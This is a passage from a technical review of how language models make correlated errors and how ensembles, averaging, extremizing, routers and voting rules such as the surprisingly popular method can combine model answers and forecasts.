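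In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure agreement that doesn't depend on knowledge. They showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each one. Across 10,000 strings, some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) as high as 0.35. Two models that each chose all four letters equally often would reach that kappa by making the same choice 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kappa already corrects for how often each model chooses each letter, so the models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways. Perhaps both tend to choose B when the string contains a B.

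Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes from shared inductive biases (built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others) and not from shared knowledge. The experiment shows that models can agree without knowing any common facts about the question. But training data could still be a cause, because models could have picked up habits from text, such as repeating a recent letter. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the agreement on real questions comes from such habits. In addition, 0.35 is the top of the range, and the study's five models came from only three families.

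### Same company, different company

Two models might also err together because the same company built them, or because one learned from the other's outputs, a process called *distillation*. Kim and colleagues found a suspicious pair on the first leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. The two models gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

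Ordinary pairs of models from different companies also err together, nearly as much as pairs from one company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether 15 open models from five families could tell true statements from false ones. They read each model's verdict both from its output and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on its internal activity. The table compares their results for two types of probe with those of the other studies.

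| Study | Errors compared | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Fermi problems, per question | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True/false statements, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True/false statements, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

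Even where a second family lowers the correlation, it may do little about the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues explain this by splitting shared error into two parts. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false statements that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the second is what correlation adds. Two independent models with error rates of 20% would both be wrong on 4% of questions. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to about 10%, and a correlation of 0.26 to about 8%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both error rates fall to 15%, the figure is about 7%, so a modest gain in accuracy reduces shared errors more than switching model family does.

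In Gorbett and colleagues' data, shared error was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs with one type of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with the other. Some of the models without a same-family partner were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. When the researchers left those families out, pairing across families still reduced shared error by at most about one percentage point.

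### Similar post-training

After learning from raw text, most models go through *post-training* on instructions, sample answers and human ratings. Companies may use similar methods for this, or even the same material. Goel and colleagues compared models of about the same size before and after post-training. CAPA rose from 0.04 to 0.17 between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, and from 0.02 to 0.16 between Falcon3 and Mistral.

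These are the largest differences that any of the studies links to a single training stage. But if tuning also made the models more confident, that alone would have raised CAPA, so the true effect may be smaller.

Architecture might matter as well. Goel and colleagues also tested a version of Falcon3 built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that nearly all current models use. After tuning, the Mamba version had a CAPA of only about 0.06 with Llama and Mistral, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the transformer version. Goel and colleagues judge that architecture matters less than training data and tuning, but these figures leave room for a larger effect than they suggest. With only one Mamba model, it's hard to say whether the design made the difference.

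Models may also share ways of reasoning. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step before answering, their average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### Tempting answers, hard questions and wrong keys

Models can also err together because of the questions themselves. Some wrong answers attract anyone who makes a common slip, whatever text they learned from. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study of competition-style mathematics problems, where models write out their own answers, the models that erred gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems that more than one model got wrong. Kohli's judges all tended to answer "contradiction" when it was wrong. That answer accounted for about half of their mistakes on the items that all nine missed, although it was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

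Difficulty can also make errors coincide, as the earlier example with trick questions showed. To test whether it explained the correlation, Kohli sorted items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The correlation would have survived the shuffle if difficulty explained it, but it dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. This rules out only difficulty as people experience it. A sentence that is easy for people can still be hard for every model, though saying so is almost the same as saying that the models err together.

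Finally, models may appear to err together because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed on a test of more than 12,000. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to a question. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. The study traced such agreement to flaws in the test.

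Wrong answer keys seem to matter most in such extreme cases. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of their 529 problems because the models agreed with each other and were far from the official answer. The researchers could independently check the value for four of these, and the models were right on all four. Yet removing all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues also found correlated errors on simple, carefully checked statements, such as those about which of two numbers is larger, where the correlation between models' outputs was 0.28.

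### Format, prompts and model size

Models' errors also correlate on the Fermi problems and the mathematics problems, which offer no options, so the limited choice of answers in multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the correlation. Wording doesn't explain it either. Kohli rewrote the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' sampling more random, and the panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes.

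In one study the format mattered a lot. Gorbett and colleagues first counted a model as accepting a statement if it gave "yes" a probability above one half, and found that pairs of models shared errors on 30.2% of false statements. Many of these errors came from a tendency to answer "yes". When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs so that each model accepted as many statements as its probe did, the figure fell to 13.3%. Pairs of probes shared errors on 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' outputs.

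Gorbett and colleagues had trained both probes in each pair on the same examples, which could have raised the correlation. Training them on separate examples lowered the correlation by 0.04 for one type of probe and left it essentially unchanged for the other.

The worry that the evidence comes from older and smaller models is harder to dismiss. Most of the models in the Fermi study have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and both that study and the one by Gorbett and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. Kohli's judges include large commercial models, but these date from 2024 and 2025. None of the studies measured shared errors among the strongest models of late 2026.

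### More correlation or less?

The best available evidence suggests that models' mistakes are becoming more similar over time. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. But both studies compared stronger and weaker models and did not track the field over time, so the trend is an inference from the fact that newer models are usually more accurate.

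Errors in the tests' answer keys could explain part of the pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions. Those questions make up at most 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but they could make up half for a model that scores 94%. Better models would then seem to converge because flawed questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Goel and colleagues' data suggest that this doesn't fully explain the pattern, since similarity was only slightly higher on the questions that the fewest models got right.

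One pair of models can have more correlated errors than another and still share fewer mistakes. If two models each miss 40% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 23% of questions. If two models each miss 10% and the correlation is 0.6, both miss the same 6.4%. But in the stronger pair, the first model makes fewer errors for the second to correct, and the second is right on a smaller share of them (36%, compared with 42% in the weaker pair).

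## Diversity and the averaging of forecasts

If models err together because they are alike, a possible remedy is to combine models that differ. But models can differ in their outputs, their errors or their evidence, and a difference in one doesn't guarantee a difference in the others.

Members have diverse outputs if they give different answers. They have diverse errors if they are wrong on different questions, or wrong in different directions. They have diverse evidence if they base their answers on different information, even if they all have access to the same information. For example, *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes two forecasters who follow the same campaign speech, one concentrating on what the candidate says and the other on how the audience reacts.

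Outputs can vary widely even when they are based on the same evidence. Suppose a program reads a weather report that supports a 70% chance of rain, then adds or subtracts a random amount before answering. Three runs might give 50%, 70% and 90%, but these answers contain no evidence beyond that one report. Identical outputs can also come from different evidence, as when two forecasters read different reports and both say 70%.

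### What averaging gains

Krogh and Vedelsby published an identity in 1994 that shows exactly how much an average gains from the spread of its members. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the members' forecasts, $\bar p$ their average, and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each member's error splits into two parts:

$$p_i-y=(p_i-\bar p)+(\bar p-y).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar p-y)$ times the average of $p_i-\bar p$, which is zero, so

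$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their spread.

Suppose three forecasts put the chance of rain at 50%, 70% and 90%, and it rains. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from their mean of 70%, is 0.027. Subtracting the spread from the average error leaves 0.09, which is the squared error of the mean forecast.

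Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast's error is never larger than the members' average error. It can easily be larger than the best member's error, and here the 90% forecast had a ninth of the average forecast's error. Spread also doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate. Without the random amounts, all three runs would have said 70%, with an error of 0.09 each. The randomness raised the members' average error by 0.027, and averaging only removed that increase.

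To see when an average beats the best member, take two models with mean squared errors $m_1<m_2$, and let $c$ be the average product of their errors. The equal-weight average has a mean squared error of $(m_1+m_2+2c)/4$, which is below $m_1$ only if

$$c<\frac{3m_1-m_2}{2}.$$

A weighted average has an easier condition to meet, since giving the weaker model some small weight helps whenever $c<m_1$. If $m_1=0.10$, $m_2=0.14$ and $c=0.09$, the equal average has an error of 0.105, which is worse than the better model alone. Giving the weaker model one sixth of the weight reduces the error to 0.098. A weaker model can therefore increase the error in an equal average even when a smaller weight would make it useful, though the gain from weighting it correctly may be tiny.

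### Why an average understates what a group knows

Averaging works well when forecasters interpret the same evidence with different random errors. When they have different evidence, the average usually stays too close to what they believed before seeing it.

Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false before anyone investigates. A forecaster who then says 70% has moved from even odds to odds of 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's evidence must be 7/3 times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. A second forecaster also says 70%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we fix whether the statement is true, their effects on the odds multiply:

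$$\frac73\times\frac73=\frac{49}{9},\qquad \frac{49}{49+9}\approx84.5\%.$$

If both forecasters read the same evidence, the second adds nothing and the pooled answer is 70%. The average is 70% in both cases.

Neyman explains the difference using log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which measure the strength of evidence. Each forecaster here has evidence worth 0.85. Because the evidence is independent, it should add up to 1.69, but averaging gives only 0.85. *Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the average further from the starting probability.

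The pooled answer depends on that starting probability. If the statement began at 90% and independent evidence brought each of two forecasters down to 70%, the pooled answer would be 37.7%. A rule that always pushed forecasts away from 50% would raise this one above 70% instead of lowering it.

Some averages also lose less information than others. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked under the first bed and another under the second. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. A plain average gives the third bed only 49.98%. Averaging the log-odds instead (*logarithmic pooling*) gives it 94.6%, because probabilities near zero have more influence on this average. Combining all the evidence from both experts gives 99.8%.

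Neyman reports that doubling the average log-odds works well on real forecasts. This is a compromise between plain averaging and treating each forecast as independent evidence. If ten forecasters each move from 50% to 70%, averaging gives 70% and doubling gives 84.5%, while ten independent pieces of evidence would justify 99.98%.

### Forecasters with overlapping evidence

Most forecasters have some evidence in common. Satopää and colleagues model this by treating the information about an event as many tiny particles, some counting for the event and some against it. The event happens if the particles sum to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of them.

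The grand total follows a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who sees a share $\delta$ of the particles, with sum $X$, should give the event a probability of $\Phi(X/\sqrt{1-\delta})$, where $\Phi$ is the same function as in the error floor above. If two forecasters each see a share $\delta$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of what each sees is common to both, the best forecast from their two sums is

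$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda-2\delta)}}\right).$$

The table applies this to two forecasters who each see a fifth of the information and both say 70%.

| Fraction of evidence in common | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|
| none | 88.7% |
| one quarter | 81.9% |
| one half | 76.7% |
| three quarters | 72.9% |
| all | 70.0% |

The top figure is higher than 84.5% because the independence here is of a different kind. The two sums are separate parts of the total that decides the outcome, so knowing both leaves less of that total unknown.

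*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that in models of this kind even the best-weighted average is under-confident and still needs extremizing. It concludes that the average needs little extremizing when the forecasts come from a team working closely together, and a lot when they come from widely different sources. Ten samples from one language model given the same news articles resemble the close team, so extremizing their average would probably make it overconfident.

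Extremizing also can't recover evidence that the forecasts don't reveal. Satopää and colleagues construct cases with the same forecasts but different correct pooled answers, as in the two-coin example.

### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for diversity in 2004. They proved a theorem about groups that search for the solution to a problem, and concluded that diverse groups can outperform groups of the most able individuals. The theorem needs several premises:

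- A problem has a finite number of possible solutions, each with a value, and one is best. A solver who starts from any solution either stays there or moves to a better one.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution is not the best, at least one type of solver can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average score.
- Members work as a relay, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.
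- An organiser fills a large pool by drawing solvers at random, with repeats allowed. One group consists of random draws and the other of the pool's top scorers.

With a large enough pool and large enough groups, the random group does better.

A small example shows why. Four solutions have values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver P can go from 1 or 2 straight to 4, but gets stuck at 3. Solver Q can only go from 3 to 4. Averaged over the four starting points, P scores 3.75 and Q scores 2.75. A large pool contains many copies of P, so the top scorers are all P and all get stuck at 3. A large random group almost certainly contains both P and Q, which together always reach 4.

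In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is essentially trivial and that its quantities don't correspond to human attributes. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further, arguing that the result depends on premises about clones and random selection that have nothing to do with diversity or ability as such. It also proves the opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from revised premises that it presents as a fairer comparison. In the example above, an organiser who had to choose two different solvers would pick P and Q on ability alone.

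In defense of the result, the philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that the random groups in Hong and Page's simulations succeeded because they were diverse, not because they were chosen at random. But Grim, Singer and colleagues found in the same year that the result depends on the kind of problem, and they advised against overinterpreting it.

The critics are right that the theorem doesn't show that diversity generally beats ability. For language models, though, the premise about clones is quite realistic, since asking the best model the same question twenty times creates such a group. The premise that members never replace a solution with a worse one is harder to meet. Programmers with a good test suite can come close, but forecasters can't, because nobody knows which of two forecasts is better until the outcome is known.

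### Do ensembles of language models forecast better?

*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in which twelve models forecast 31 yes/no questions. Their combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. This was a striking result for the models of the time, but matching a human crowd doesn't show that the combined forecasts were better than the best single model's.

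In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models to combine when a user is limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 tournament and fixed prompts containing evidence gathered beforehand. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 permitted combinations.

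The best team took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it was the hardest member to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The drop was 0.6 points without the specially trained model, and less than 0.1 when only GPT-5 or only Gemini 3 Pro was excluded, because those two made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

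These gains are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on and gave no confidence intervals. They also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so they could not test a team of five forecasts from the best model. Their ranking of how much each member mattered is plausible, but it needs testing on new questions.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by excluding the strongest model from the ensemble. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 forecasting questions. In each group, they tried to beat the strongest model with pairs of weaker ones. For some methods of combining forecasts, they learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

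| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs at least as good as both their members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Plain average of probabilities | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with learned weights on probabilities matched or beat the strongest model. That rate is higher than the 28.1% in the table, but each group had about 70 pairs on average, and Peng and colleagues identified the winners from their test scores. A user who had to choose a pair in advance would succeed less often. Larger ensembles helped little. The method succeeded in 12 groups with three members and in 11 with four or five.

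Peng and colleagues didn't require the learned weights to add up to one, so besides balancing two models, the method could lower every forecast if the models tended to overestimate. They report that correcting single models in this way doesn't generally explain the gains. The gains were more common in finance than in politics. The strongest models in the finance groups were easier to improve on, because their mean squared errors were 0.210 to 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

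Peng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Igor Douven, who combined forecasts from fifteen models. Methods that learned from past results, including a neural network, outperformed both the individual models and the standard averages. Douven found that disagreement between the models was an important source of the gain. A plain average discards this disagreement, but a learned method can use it as information about the question.

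The clearest negative result comes from a tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), where models predicted which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Each model compared every pair of projects, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the final ranking by money raised. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a correlation of 0.74, which meant it put about 79% of pairs in the right order.

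No combination clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The top three models together scored about 0.69, and an ensemble of all 20 also scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the best human expert, who had scored 0.45 alone, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.67. One pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Several differences between the studies help explain why ensembles did well in some and not in others. Aitchison and colleagues' models scored within a few points of each other, so adding a different one reduced accuracy only slightly. In the Kickstarter tournament, the average model scored only about 0.51, far below the best, and the ensembles weighted every member equally. Peng and colleagues had enough resolved questions to estimate which models should get more weight, but the 30 Kickstarter projects would have been too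 few for this. The Kickstarter models were also all given the same short summaries, which limited the evidence they could contribute.

The choice of baseline also matters, because Csaszar and colleagues knew that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model only after the results came in. When they repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the models' new ranking correlated with the earlier one at only about 0.54. Someone choosing a single model in advance could easily have picked a worse one, so an ensemble might still be the safer choice.

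### Where useful diversity comes from

The cheapest way to get several answers is to ask one model repeatedly. Suppose a model's numerical answers to a question have an average error of $b$, and vary around that average with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ independent samples then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More samples shrink the second term but leave $b$ unchanged. To reduce $b$, we need answers that are wrong in a different direction.

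Talebirad and colleagues compared the two approaches by having three older models estimate people's weight, the mass of small objects and the price of products from photographs. For the first two tasks, they also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Taking 15 answers from each model at each of five temperatures did not significantly improve on one answer per model at temperature zero. Combining models did help, and the median of the three was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses on average. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer than any of them. Single models sometimes did better than the median, but none was consistently the best. With only 100 items per task, these results are suggestive at most for current models.

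Different prompts could in principle lead one model to approach a problem in different ways. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The standard method ran gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem with the same prompt and took a weighted vote. Over 21 runs, it solved an average of 39.3 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then told some of the eight attempts to begin with small cases, work backwards from the answer or classify the problem first. Three such mixtures solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. With a prompt to write code first, the model solved 41, but only 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test.

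These results show no reliable gain from mixing prompts. They don't show much harm either, because each mixture was run only once and the differences are within normal variation. Changing the model had a far bigger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0 problems on average with the same number of attempts.

Nitarach argues that random sampling had already made the attempts' errors uncorrelated, so the prompts had nothing left to improve. The evidence is negative correlations calculated separately for each problem. However, the formula gives $-1/(N-1)$ for any problem that some of the $N$ attempts solve and others don't, regardless of how the model behaves. With eight attempts, this is −0.143. Only a comparison across problems can show whether attempts tend to fail on the same ones, so their errors may still have been strongly correlated.

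Further training can make an existing model usefully different from others, without the need to build a new one. In Aitchison and colleagues' experiments, the specially trained gpt-oss-120b received about half the weight in the best three-model mixtures. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. But the training prepared that model for forecasting as well as making it different, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

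In *mixture-of-agents* systems, several models answer a question, and another model reads their answers and writes a new one, sometimes over several rounds. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that sampled the single best model repeatedly to get all the answers. The simpler version usually did better. They concluded that the diversity gained by mixing in other models often doesn't make up for the loss in answer quality. This fits the condition for averages, where a different model helps only if it isn't too much weaker.

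In theory, giving the members different evidence should help most, because only this method can raise the limit on what an ideal reasoner could conclude. It is also the case where extremizing makes sense. But none of these forecasting studies isolated the effect of different evidence by giving the same models first identical and then different search results.

### Choosing models that fail differently

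A user who wants a diverse ensemble has to decide which differences to look for. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a method that needs no questions with known answers. They collected responses by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of each pair compressed together. If $C(x)$ is the size of text $x$ after compression and $xy$ is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

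$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. Their distance is 0.8 if they take 800 bytes when compressed together, and 0.4 if they share many patterns and take only 600. Texts can seem close just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the shuffled ones.

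They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Among pairs of similar accuracy, those whose responses differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs did. Pairs that were further apart on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after accounting for accuracy and meaning, although the average correlation was a modest −0.22. The result was weaker when the measure used gzip or bzip2, two common compression programs.

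Tieman and Markou used the measure to pick the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible five-model ensembles. When ensembles answered only if at least three members agreed, the diverse ones got 72.4 of every 100 questions right and 11.4 wrong, compared with 71.6 right and 12.7 wrong for other ensembles of similar accuracy. So choosing for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou compared ensembles only with each other, so the improvement doesn't show that diverse ensembles would beat the best single model.

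## Choosing or combining answers, and the questions every model misses

Many ensembles, including majority votes and routers, are *selection rules*, meaning that their output is always one member's answer. A *cascade* is also a selection rule. It sends a question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the cheap model's answer seems uncertain.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a limit on any rule that selects one of the members' answers. If every member is wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions (the all-wrong rate), the rule's accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$, because it has only wrong answers to select from on those questions. A rule that picked a right answer whenever there was one would reach this limit.

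If the best single model has accuracy $a$ and every model misses a share $\beta$ of the questions, any selection rule can add at most $1-\beta-a$. This is the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and some other model gets right. A low $\beta$ therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the best model's accuracy may already be close to the limit of $1-\beta$.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

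The error correlations between pairs of models don't determine the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model misses. Suppose three models each get half of a set of yes/no questions wrong, and any two of them err independently. The all-wrong rate can still be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

| Number of models wrong on a question | All-wrong rate | Limit for selection rules | Majority vote |
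|---|---|---|---|
| Always even (0 or 2) | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Any (fully independent errors) | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Always odd (1 or 3) | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

In the first row, all three models are right on a quarter of the questions, and each of the three pairs is wrong on a different quarter. In the last row, each model is the only one wrong on a quarter of the questions, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter. In every row, any two models are both wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Chen uses the first and last rows to prove that no formula based on pairwise correlations can give the all-wrong rate.

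The limit and the majority vote also move in opposite directions here. In the first row, the minority answer is right whenever the models disagree, so someone who knew the pattern could follow it and always be right. In the last row, the best policy is to follow the majority when the models disagree and reverse their answer when they are unanimous. This policy is also always right. It beats the 75% limit on selection rules because it returns an answer that no model gave on unanimous questions. As with the coins, all three models' answers together determine the correct answer, but any two give no information about it.

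Real models are unlikely to follow such neat patterns. More realistically, there may be a few questions that every model misses. Suppose all models fail on 5% of questions, and on the rest each errs independently 16% of the time. Two models are then both wrong on 7.4% of questions, three are all wrong on 5.4%, and adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%. The Gaussian copula, which Turkmen and colleagues used for their error floor, can't represent questions that every model is certain to miss. It gives every model some chance of answering even the hardest question correctly, so the all-wrong rate it predicts shrinks towards zero as models are added.

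### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

Chen measured the all-wrong rate in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 answered 330 of the competition-style mathematics problems in MATH-500, and 17 of these (5.2%) were missed by every model. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. When Chen drew smaller pools at random, the prediction was right for two models and became steadily worse as the pool grew, as would be expected if some questions defeat every model.

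| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | All-wrong rate | Limit for selection rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

These rates rest on few questions. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the rate for programming comes from five problems. Some of the 17 mathematics failures may also be marking errors. A best score of 83.6% is low for a pool this strong, and Chen's automatic grader accepts only answers in the expected form. (Chen had to replace an earlier grader that was off by 26 percentage points for one model.)

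Question format can affect how many questions every model misses. Chen removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had 18 models write their own answers, which a panel of five models marked. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%), though in multiple-choice form there were none that every model missed.

Part of this difference is due to luck. If eighteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time, so a multiple-choice test can hide questions that none of the models know how to answer. The 12.7% also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. It falls to 3.8% if an answer needs only one judge's approval, and rises to 24.1% if it needs approval from all of them.

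Even where the limit leaves room for improvement, a router has to pick the right model for each question. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models and an easier mix of questions, where the best model answered 92.3% correctly and the limit was 96.7%. A simple router trained on the words of each question captured about 9% of the available gain, but the confidence interval ran from −67% to 50%. Two others, which were more elaborate, did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read a summary of every model's strengths and chose the best overall model every time.

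Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, the wording of a question is little help in predicting which model will be right. That may be true, but the available gain was only about 21 of 480 questions, which is very little for a router to learn from. Chen did not train routers for the 67-model pool.

A router with far more training did better. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu, which sends each input to one model from a pool that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The company ran the models repeatedly on a large collection of questions with known answers and trained Fugu to predict which would do best. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, Fugu scored 92.9%, compared with 88.5% for the best of those three. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, Fugu scored 59.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Most of the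 single-model scores came from the models' providers, so differences in testing may explain part of these gaps.

### Does the group know what one member knows?

Four models that always answer A, B, C and D respectively have an all-wrong rate of zero on any four-option test. Their answers don't help anyone identify the correct option, because each model is right only by chance.

Chance may also explain part of the Colombian law result, in which at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that all the models missed five of the 305 questions, and that only one to three models answered another 22 correctly. Blind guessing would produce an average of 3.75 right answers per question. If we credit the group only with questions that at least four models got right, its score falls to 91.1%, barely above the best model's 90.5%.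 This threshold is too strict, since three right answers could come from the three strongest models and reflect real knowledge. But the drop shows how much of the group's apparent knowledge depends on questions where the models did no better than guessers.

A lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of the questions that every model missed, either. One asked about a document that the models hadn't been given, two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, and the paper classes the other two as ambiguous or as matters of contested doctrine. On average, 87% of the models that missed any given question chose the same wrong answer.

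A group of models has usable knowledge of an answer only if someone could work it out from what the models can provide. When one model disagrees with the rest on a multiple-choice question, the letter it picks isn't enough. If it can also cite the article of law that settles the question, others can check the citation, and the whole group can then use the answer. If it can't, someone could ask it again without the options, since a model that had only guessed would rarely give the same answer.

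### Rules for finding an informed minority

When only a minority of models give the right answer, a rule needs information beyond the votes to identify it, such as the models' stated confidence. Suppose two models answer yes with 60% confidence and a third answers no with 95%. A rule that takes the most confident answer returns no, while one that adds up the confidence for each answer returns yes, by 120 to 95. Both rules work only if models are more confident when they are right.

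In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people to predict how others will vote as well as to vote themselves. Their *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know the answer is no, but expect 80% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for yes is

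$$0.8\times95\%+0.2\times80\%=92\%.$$

Only 80% actually vote yes, so no is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

The rule works because a person's prediction of the vote is an average of the votes expected under each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose everyone agrees that all voters would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 80% would if it weren't. Someone who is 75% sure that it is the capital predicts $0.75\times100\%+0.25\times80\%=95\%$, and someone who knows that it isn't predicts 80%. All predictions lie between 80% and 100%, while the actual yes vote in a large group is about 80% if the answer is no and 100% if it is yes. The average prediction is therefore too high when the answer is no and too low when it is yes. This lets the rule find the truth even when most people are wrong, provided that voters start from the same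 probabilities, that each answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and that some voters are uncertain or mistaken.

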